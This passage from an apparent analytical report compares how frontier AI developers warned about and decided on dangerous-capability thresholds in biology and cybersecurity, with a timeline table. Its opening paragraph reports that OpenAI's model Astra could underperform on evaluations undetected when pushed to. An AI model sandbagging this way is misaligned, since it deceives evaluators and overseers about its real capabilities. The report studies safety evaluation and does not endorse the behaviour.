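If the conclusion depends mainly on what the models can't do, the case for it is an inability argument, which will stop holding as the models improve. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its own case, that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when pushed to do so, which suggests that a frontier model already has at least one covert capability.

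### How long the warnings lasted

The cases differ in how much notice the developer gave and in what finally moved it to act.

| Case | Public warning | Decision | Time between | Evidence that moved the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology | February 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | 3 months | Uplift too near the limit to rule out the threshold |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | February 2025 | Treated as High, July 2025 | 5 months | Growing ability, without definitive evidence of help to novices |
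| OpenAI models, cybersecurity | December 2025 | Treated as High, February 2026 | 2 months | The trend had already led OpenAI to plan for High |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cybersecurity | Spring 2025 | CCL still not reached in November 2025 | At least 6 months | Strong results on cybersecurity challenges |
| Astra, cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | Critical, 1 September 2026 | 25 days | Working exploits for previously unknown flaws |

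The 25 days in the last row are not comparable with the months in the rows above. The earlier warnings were about models that the company had not yet released and, in most cases, had not finished testing. OpenAI's August warning was about a model that it had already tested and that may well have been past the threshold at the time. OpenAI spent the 25 days gathering the proof. Its most recent warning before the capability arrived was in February 2026, when it began treating its models as High. That gave it about six months, and it improved its cyber safeguards with each release in between.

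None of the public warnings gave a distance in units that outsiders could track from one model to the next. Developers also report their results in different terms, which makes tracking harder. OpenAI names a level, and the Astra system card describes the model as the first "to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability". Google reported separately on the alert threshold and the CCL for the two Gemini models. Anthropic's Risk Reports also discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold, but their main ratings describe the risk that remains after safeguards. A "low" rating could therefore apply to a weak model or to a dangerous one with good safeguards, and it could stay the same while a model went from weak to dangerous but well protected.

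The evidence developers needed depended on what they were trying to establish. Anthropic applied ASL-3 and OpenAI applied its High rating in biology once tests no longer showed that the models were below the threshold. OpenAI was also willing to tighten security around Astra on a suspicion, but it declared the model Critical only after watching it do what the definition describes. Developers can't confirm that a model has crossed a biology threshold this way because the demonstration would mean making a weapon, so Anthropic and OpenAI have had to leave the question about their 2025 models open.
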